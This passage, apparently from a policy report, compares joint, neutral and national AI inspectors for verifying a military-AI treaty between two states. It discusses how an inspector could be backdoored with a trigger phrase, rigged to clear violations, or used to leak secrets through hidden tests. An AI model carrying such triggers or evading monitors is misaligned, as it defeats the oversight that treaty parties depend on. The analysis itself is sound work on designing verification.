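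If the states can't agree on an update to fix a flaw, the outcome depends on what the treaty says should happen in that case. If the old version keeps running, a state that benefits from the flaw can block the fix by refusing to sign it. If inspections stop, a state that dislikes them can report an urgent flaw whenever an inspection is due.

Either state could safely make a narrower kind of emergency fix alone if the treaty let it add a filter that can only change a verdict to "no finding". B's filter would look for the phrase and block the false "compliant", but it could not accuse A of anything. It also would not raise the maximum amount of information a verdict could leak, because there would still be only three possible answers. B could misuse the filter to block honest verdicts, so it should expire after perhaps 30 days, and the verdicts it blocks should count towards B's share of the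 limit on inconclusive results. Human inspectors or a simple program could do some of the checking until the states agreed on a proper repair.

A slow approval process causes trouble even when nobody acts in bad faith. If an update takes nine months and A replaces its command model every three, each new inspector will have to inspect models three generations newer than those it was built for. It may not recognise a new way of passing orders, and its old test scores will not reveal this. The states could force a review by giving every version an expiry date, but a state that wanted to end inspections could then wait for the current version to expire.

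The delay is less harmful if A keeps its records, because a later inspector may still find the violation, though too late to prevent a strike. Readable rules, such as a limit on approvals per minute, also take less time to review than weights and need no retraining when A changes its model.

### Stopping, suspending and destroying

Stopping one inspection means cutting the power and wiping the machine before it gives a verdict. Suspending the inspector takes the current version out of use everywhere until the states restore it. Destroying it means deleting the weights and the signing keys, after which the states would have to build another. Destruction should need more people to agree, because a mistake could take years to repair, compared with a day for a mistaken stop.

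| | If either state can stop an inspection | If both must agree to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peace | A can end an inspection that it expects to fail | B can insist on finishing an inspection with a faulty machine |
| Crisis | B may see the stop as preparation for an attack | A has to let B's machine go on reading its command logs |
| Withdrawal | Inspections end when A chooses | B can object, but A owns the building |

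In practice, A can always stop an inspection on its own territory. Harack and colleagues warn that "unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines all potential hardware governance", and A could simply switch off the power. A treaty clause requiring B's consent to a shutdown would therefore depend on A choosing to honour it. The clause would also be dangerous if the inspector started to interfere with A's network, because A's guards would need to act within seconds.

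The better rule lets either state stop an inspection but not hide that it did so. B should receive a fixed message that an inspection has stopped, without a reason. The treaty should limit stops as it limits refusals. Cankaya proposes a similar limit for technical faults.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already works roughly like this. Host countries own and operate the stations, which sign their data before sending it to an international centre in Vienna so that the centre can detect tampering. In August 2019, however, several Russian stations that check the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data after a deadly explosion at a missile test site. Russia said that sharing the data was voluntary. Signing data does not prevent a host from withholding it, but everyone could see that the stations had stopped transmitting.

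Stopping the inspector would be most dangerous in a crisis. Twigg and Scott (2000) write that during the Cuban missile crisis the American authorities treated the readiness of Soviet missiles as a sign of Moscow's intentions. If A shut out the inspector during a confrontation, B could easily draw a similar conclusion about A. Even the allies who shared the Thor keys had difficulty, because British and American crews were on different levels of alert.

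A and B could agree in advance that either may suspend inspections for 72 hours, and practise doing so in peacetime. This would make a pause less alarming, although it would give a cheater three days without inspection. The suspension should end after 72 hours unless both states extended it. If A refused to resume inspections, B could not force it to, but B would know that A had broken a clear rule.

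Withdrawal needs its own rules, because a departing state has little reason to cooperate. A treaty might require six months' notice and a final inspection. Afterwards, A could get rid of the equipment, but B would still know what it had learned about the inspector, and A could not prove that it had deleted its own copies. Each state should therefore assume that the other will keep the weights. This is a good reason to train the inspector on invented logs as far as possible, so that a leftover copy contains few real secrets.

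### Erasing what the inspector saw

After an ordinary inspection, A will want to be sure that no trace of its logs remains. Reading the logs does not change the inspector's weights, so any trace would be left in the computer that runs it. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to ensure that no data remained from one use to the next, so operators had to isolate the chips and switch them off and on again.

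Switching off the power clears working memory but not a solid-state drive. These drives contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach, and Cankaya lists data hidden there as an open problem. A and B could avoid this problem by banning drives from the room. The machine would load the inspector from a read-only disc at the start of each inspection, and A would keep the disc and the hardware afterwards. If B needed to check for tampering, it could take apart one of the spare machines instead.

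B may also need the logs themselves in a later dispute. Leaving them with A protects A's secrets but gives A something to bargain with. The IAEA has faced this problem. When it shares equipment with a plant operator or a national authority, it insists on reaching its own conclusions, so it needs data that the other user cannot have altered. But in February 2021 Iran began withholding recordings from the agency's cameras and said it would delete them if the United States did not lift sanctions. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed.

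B's fingerprints would expose any change to A's logs, but they could not restore logs that A had destroyed. The states could store an encrypted copy in a third country and split the key between them, so that neither could read it alone. A would then have to trust the encryption for decades. Harack and colleagues suggest that states start with long delays before revealing sensitive records and shorten them as trust grows. For command logs, A might accept a delay of ten years, by which time its sensors and procedures would have changed. B would learn about a hidden violation too late to act on it, but A's leaders would know that the evidence might come out in their lifetimes.

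## Joint, third-party and duplicate national inspectors compared

States have usually inspected each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 inspection arrangements in 31 arms control agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 arrangements in two-party agreements, but under only 20 of the 38 in agreements with more parties. Of the other 18 arrangements in those larger agreements, ten used a body that the treaty had created and eight used an existing outside organisation.

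This seems to favour duplicate national inspectors for States A and B, but the record is a weaker guide than it looks.

### What the treaty record can show

The data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which researches nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. Chennery and colleagues analysed them at a two-day online event in April 2026 that drew more than 20 teams, according to the Centre's *AMC Data*. Each entry is one inspection arrangement, so a treaty can have several entries. The INF Treaty, for example, had separate arrangements for checking the initial declarations and for watching the destruction of missiles. The coding has a category for each of the three kinds of inspector in the count, but none for an inspector that both sides build.

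Thirty-one agreements are a small sample, and the 99 arrangements in them are not independent, because negotiators who chose mutual inspection for one part of a treaty would probably choose it for the rest. The number of agreements is also uncertain, since Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* uses the same 99 arrangements but counts 33 treaties.

Leklem and Maheshwari think neutral bodies are more common in large agreements partly because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable. Two states need only two inspection teams, one for each direction. If all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention inspected each other, there would be 193 × 192 = 37,056 combinations of inspector and host. This doesn't show that neutral bodies inspect better, and the problem doesn't arise for A and B, which have only each other to inspect. Their other reason is that governments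 find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated, which does apply to A and B.

Chennery and colleagues also found that treaty bodies and outside organisations carry out nine of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection, in which a state demands a check because it suspects a breach. They take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. But the data cover what treaties allow, not what inspectors have done. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to a challenge inspection, and Leklem and Maheshwari note that states tend not to use such rights when the suspected state has a powerful ally.

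Another team at the event, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), scored the strictness of inspections under 31 agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*, giving most weight to the number of inspection methods and the depth of access. START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54), all between Washington and Moscow, scored highest. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team attributes the high scores to political symmetry, since each superpower could demand the same access from the other. However, they chose the weights themselves, and their score measures what a treaty provides for rather than how much cheating it catches. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth with 49 and used IAEA inspectors, so a neutral body can also have strong powers.

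Most of the strict arrangements also come from one period. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Governments accepted these arrangements for human inspectors, who were mostly counting weapons, so the record cannot show how governments would react to a machine that reads their command logs.

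### One inspector built by both states

A joint inspector would make it harder for either government to dismiss a verdict as enemy propaganda, because engineers from both states would have chosen its training examples and tested it. The negotiators would also have had to settle many arguments about human approval before anyone could train it. And A would have only one machine to search for transmitters.

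The typical failure of a joint inspector is a flaw that affects both countries. If the inspector judges strike orders disguised as target lists to be harmless, it will do so in every facility in both countries. Neither government may want to look for such a flaw after telling its own public that the inspector is sound.

The nearest thing to a joint inspectorate is ABACC, an agency that Brazil and Argentina created in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, but they all work for the agency and follow its procedures. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs it. The agency has outlasted many changes of government in both countries, unlike the US–Chinese dialogue that began in Geneva.

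As friendly neighbours, Brazil and Argentina could agree to overlook the same violation, and other countries would have no way to know. The IAEA therefore inspects alongside ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, under an agreement between the two countries and the two agencies, and draws its own conclusions. A and B could use a similar outside check to look for faults in their jointly built inspector that neither of them intended. But Brazil and Argentina had begun to reconcile before they founded ABACC, and neither had nuclear weapons, so their success is weak evidence that joint inspection would work between armed enemies.

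### An inspector run by a neutral body

A neutral body could keep the inspector's weights and secret test cases away from both states, so neither could rehearse against them. Harack and colleagues suggest placing the computers that do the checking in a neutral country, in a building that both sides guard and monitor. Each side might keep the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked. Harack and colleagues see little reason to think the host country would gain much power, especially if several countries had such centres. But A would have to send its command logs abroad, which few armed forces would accept.

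One danger is that a state could capture the body and use it for its own purposes. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. If B did the same with a neutral AI inspector, A would unknowingly give its secrets to B. Other countries' spies would also have a single target.

The body may also lack the technical skill for the job. Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A team of 50 engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year. Two great powers could afford that, but an international organisation would find it awkward to pay some staff ten times as much as others. If A and B led in AI, as the United States and China do, many of the best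 candidates would be their citizens.

Staffing rules can add to the problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors and generally limits their service to seven years, a limit that Leklem and Maheshwari say drives expertise away. Its inspection procedures date from 1997 and still largely work, because chemical weapons have hardly changed. But AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so a neutral body would need to keep retraining its AI inspector and hiring people who understood the latest models.

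The IAEA is better at routine monitoring. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two per facility, and its cameras and seals cover much of the time between visits. But before the Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. These neutral inspectors could check what Iraq declared but had little power to search for anything else. A treaty that gave a neutral AI inspector only the logs A chose to declare would repeat this mistake.

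### One inspector built by each state

With duplicate inspectors, A and B don't have to train a model together or reveal their best methods to each other. If A plants a flaw in its own inspector, B's still works. Each government can also explain to its generals why it trusts the result, because its own engineers built the inspector that produced it.

The INF Treaty shows that national inspectors can work well. Leklem and Maheshwari describe how 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. After an inspection, the leader of the visiting team and a member of the host's escort both signed a factual report. They could usually agree on the facts because both could look at the same missile. If A's and B's AI inspectors disagree about a log, the two countries' officers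 can't settle it the same way, because only A's officers can read the log.

Duplicates may also leak more than a joint inspector. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could use secret test material to explore its rival's weaknesses, for example by checking whether the rival's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. B's inspector could show A's targeting model a picture of a camouflaged tank and return "no finding" if the model missed it, and B could learn from that one result how to hide its tanks.

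As one remedy, Harack and colleagues propose that B declare what its secret tests are for and how they are built. The two sides would then replace random parts of the tests with public versions they had developed together. If the inspector's behaviour changed sharply, A would have reason to think B's declaration was false. This would probably expose a crude trick, but a camouflage test that affected one verdict in a thousand could easily go undetected.

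### When two inspectors disagree

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 command systems break the treaty, and that A and B each run an inspector that misses 5 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant systems. If the inspectors' errors are independent, both miss a given violation 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025).

How much A and B gain from this depends on what they do with the two verdicts.

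| Rule | Violations reported at once | Compliant systems accused | Cases that need another step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both inspectors must accuse | 18.1 of 20 | 0.4 | None |
| One accusation is enough | 19.95 of 20 | 38.8 | None |
| Disagreement leads to a review | 18.1 of 20 | 0.4 | 40.3, including 1.9 violations |

Requiring both A and B to accuse nearly eliminates false accusations, but the share of violations that go unreported rises from 5 to almost 10 per cent. If one accusation is enough, they report almost every violation, but about two-thirds of the accusations are false. A review avoids both problems only if reviewers can find about two violations among 40 disputed cases.

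The figures change a good deal if the inspectors make the same mistakes, as AI models often do. Suppose that half of each inspector's misses have a common cause, such as the disguised target lists. Both inspectors would then miss at least 2.5 per cent of violations, ten times as many as if their misses were independent, and none of these cases would reach a review. The true share would be slightly higher because some of their other misses would coincide by chance.

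Shared false alarms would weaken the rule that both inspectors must accuse a system. If the inspectors also shared half of their false alarms, they would both accuse about ten compliant systems instead of 0.4, and about a third of their unanimous accusations would be false.

Harack and colleagues suggest combining independent checks, so that a cheater has to get past all of them. Two inspectors are more likely to make independent mistakes if they examine different evidence. For instance, if one read the command logs and the other looked at network traffic, a misleading phrase in a log would fool only the first.

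All of these figures assume that both inspectors are honest. A has little reason to build an inspector that reports A's own violations. If its inspector clears every system in A's facilities, the results are much worse:

- If both inspectors must accuse, A has a veto and nobody ever reports a violation by A.
- If one accusation is enough, A's inspector adds nothing and everything depends on B's, with its original 5 per cent of misses. B can also accuse A whenever it likes.
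- If disagreement leads to a review, every accusation that B's inspector makes against A goes to the reviewers.

B might not notice the rigging by counting disputes. Suppose all 1,000 systems belong to A. Two honest inspectors would disagree about 40 of them, while B's honest inspector and A's rigged one would disagree about 39. The only sign of rigging would be that A's inspector never agreed with an accusation by B's inspector, but an honest inspector might never agree with one either if A had kept the treaty.

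B could mix staged violations with the real logs, and A's inspector would lose its vote if it caught fewer than 95 per cent of the staged ones. This would expose an inspector that cleared everything, but not one that A had trained to ignore violations only in logs containing a certain phrase.

Cankaya's rule that all the computers in the sealed room must agree works when they all run the same computation. With separate national inspectors, the rule would give the host a veto over judgments on which the inspectors can differ even when none has been rigged.

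The rule also affects how much information can leak. If B sees both inspectors' verdicts, the nine possible combinations can carry about 3.2 bits per inspection, compared with 1.6 for a single inspector. If B sees only an agreed verdict or the word "disagreement", the four possible messages can carry two bits. The second arrangement is safer for A, but B would not learn from the message whether its own inspector had made the accusation.

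### How treaty commissions dealt with disputes

A review needs a body to conduct it, such as the Standing Consultative Commission that the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to handle questions about their first agreements on missiles and missile defences. The Commission met in private, usually twice a year, and could settle questions only if both governments agreed.

The commission worked best when the accused state could offer an explanation that its rival could check. In 1973 the United States asked about new Soviet silos that might have held extra missiles. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control posts. The United States checked this answer against its own intelligence and closed the matter in 1977.

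The commission was much less successful with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, but this one stood deep inside the Soviet Union. The United States objected from 1983. Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. American satellites could photograph the radar throughout, so its location and direction were never in doubt. In a dispute over a command log, B would not have even this kind of independent evidence.

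The last big dispute under the INF Treaty was more like one A and B might have. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed, but it did not publicly name the missile until 2017. Russia complained that the accusation was too vague to answer. The treaty's commission discussed the dispute in 2016 and 2017 without settling it. Russia displayed the missile's launch tube in January 2019, but the United States replied that a stationary display could not show how far the missile had flown. The treaty ended that August.

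A bare AI verdict of "not compliant" would be vaguer still. A list of agreed reasons would help the commission start its work, and repeating the inspection on stored logs could rule out a computer fault. If the two sides then agreed that an officer had approved each order in two seconds, the commission could decide whether this was compliant and write a rule for future cases. The commission would do much worse if A denied the facts and refused to show the log.

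The number of disputes would also be a problem. If the inspectors examined 1,000 systems a month and disagreed on 40 of them, a commission that met twice a year would face 240 disputes at each meeting. Specialists would need to settle most of these, leaving the diplomats to decide questions about what the treaty means.

Multilateral bodies can act despite one state's objections. In April 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to suspend some of Syria's rights after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks, although Russia opposed the move. In a two-member commission, neither A nor B could outvote the other. They could let a neutral chair cast the deciding vote, but the losing state would still control its own command centres.

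A commission also depends on the treaty it serves. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) reports that Russia announced it would stop taking part in the verification and consultation required by New START. Russia and the United States thus lost inspections and their agreed forum for discussing complaints at the same time. A and B could set up their commission under a separate agreement that would stay in force if inspections stopped.

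### People as the last step

Harack and colleagues describe how human assessors could settle a dispute without revealing much of what they learn. The assessors would enter a neutral facility monitored by both sides, where they would read only the material the host had agreed to show. They would report each judgment as a single bit, perhaps by something as simple as raising a flag visible from far outside the building. They might then be barred for several years from working for any government or leading AI company.

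Assessors who see the most sensitive secrets might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases but think states could hold it in reserve for a dispute that might otherwise destroy an important agreement. State A would probably accept such assessors more readily than state B's own officers.

If the assessors had to settle every disagreement, then at 40 disputes per 1,000 systems they would read about 38 logs from compliant systems to find two violations. The inspectors should therefore repeat their work first, using several wordings of each log, and send the assessors only the disagreements that remain. Daley suggests a similar panel for judging whether monitoring equipment works. A panel that both sides trust would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. For a disputed log, that could mean reporting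 "probably approved" instead of forcing a yes or no, though this would take a few more bits.

### The three designs side by side

| | Joint inspector | Neutral body's inspector | Duplicate national inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden behaviour | One planted flaw affects every inspection | Both states depend on the body's engineers to find flaws | A flaw in one inspector leaves the other working |
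| Leakage | Both states can examine the whole inspector before use | A's secrets may reach other countries as well as B | B can hide its own questions in its inspector |
| Bias | One standard for both, but any bias in it goes everywhere | Less tied to either state, but open to pressure from whoever pays for it | Each inspector may favour its own country |
| Control | Both must approve updates | The body decides within the limits of the treaty | Each state updates its own, but the host must admit the new version |
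| Cost | One inspector, with two states checking every change | A new institution with expensive staff | Two inspectors and a continuing review of disagreements |
| Disputes | No second opinion when a state rejects the verdict | Members can vote, but the loser may ignore them | Frequent disagreements that someone else has to settle |

A would probably find a joint inspector easiest to admit, because it is the option whose contents A knows best. B may prefer duplicates, since its own engineers would control the inspector it relies on. Neither state is likely to rely on a neutral body alone to inspect military command systems. Harack and colleagues rate even a less intrusive agreement, the detailed regulation of AI-enabled weapons, as very difficult to verify today and still difficult after five years of serious effort.

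### Combining the designs

A and B could add a neutral inspector to the two national ones and report a violation when any two of the three accuse. If the inspectors' errors are independent, this rule would miss about 0.7 per cent of violations and falsely accuse about 0.1 per cent of compliant systems. In the example of 1,000 systems, it would on average catch 19.9 of the 20 violations and make about one false accusation. No two-inspector rule does as well on both measures without a review.

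A majority vote would also work with one dishonest inspector. If A's inspector cleared everything in A's facilities, B's and the neutral one could still report a violation together. But if B's inspector also accused A every time, the neutral inspector would decide every case alone and miss 5 per cent of violations. The neutral body would therefore need the technical ability to do the whole inspection itself. If half of each inspector's misses had a cause common to all three, the majority would still miss at least 2.5 per cent of violations.

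Another combination would use each design for the part of the job it suits. A and B would jointly write the definitions, the test cases and a short program that checks times and approvals. Their national inspectors would examine only the cases the program could not settle, and neutral assessors would see only the cases on which the inspectors still disagreed. If the program settled 900 of 1,000 systems, the inspectors would have 100 left. They would probably disagree about more than 4 per cent of these, because the program would already have settled the easy cases. Even if they disagreed about 20 per cent, the assessors would have 20 disputes instead of 40.

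This arrangement avoids the risks of joint training, but it does not deal with B's hidden questions, and A would still have to admit a machine that B had built. A could limit the damage by letting B's inspector read only the undecided logs, but A might then write its worst violations so that the short program cleared them. The inspectors would therefore also have to read a random sample of the cleared logs.

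Leklem and Maheshwari propose a different division for a treaty with many members. A permanent network would watch power use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a visit by inspectors, so no government would have to accuse a powerful country. B would hardly need encouragement to accuse A, but an automatic trigger would still let B ask for an inspection in a crisis without seeming to provoke A. The trigger would have to be something simple, such as an unexplained gap in the fingerprints of A's traffic, because power readings cannot reveal an unapproved strike order.

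A and B could also change the design over time. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with oversight between governments and AI laboratories while preparing a future international inspectorate. According to Harack and colleagues, neutral inspectors could begin the work and gradually give way to the two states' own, or the states could begin and hand over to an institution once it existed. The second approach seems more practical for A and B, because no neutral body yet has the engineers, and creating one could take longer than building two national inspectors.

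A and B could start before signing a treaty by running their national inspectors on the same invented logs. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods of detecting nuclear explosions that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. A and B would need to move much faster, but from a few months of tests on several thousand invented logs they would learn how many assessors they needed, and whether a neutral inspector that used a different base model caught any of the violations that both national inspectors missed.
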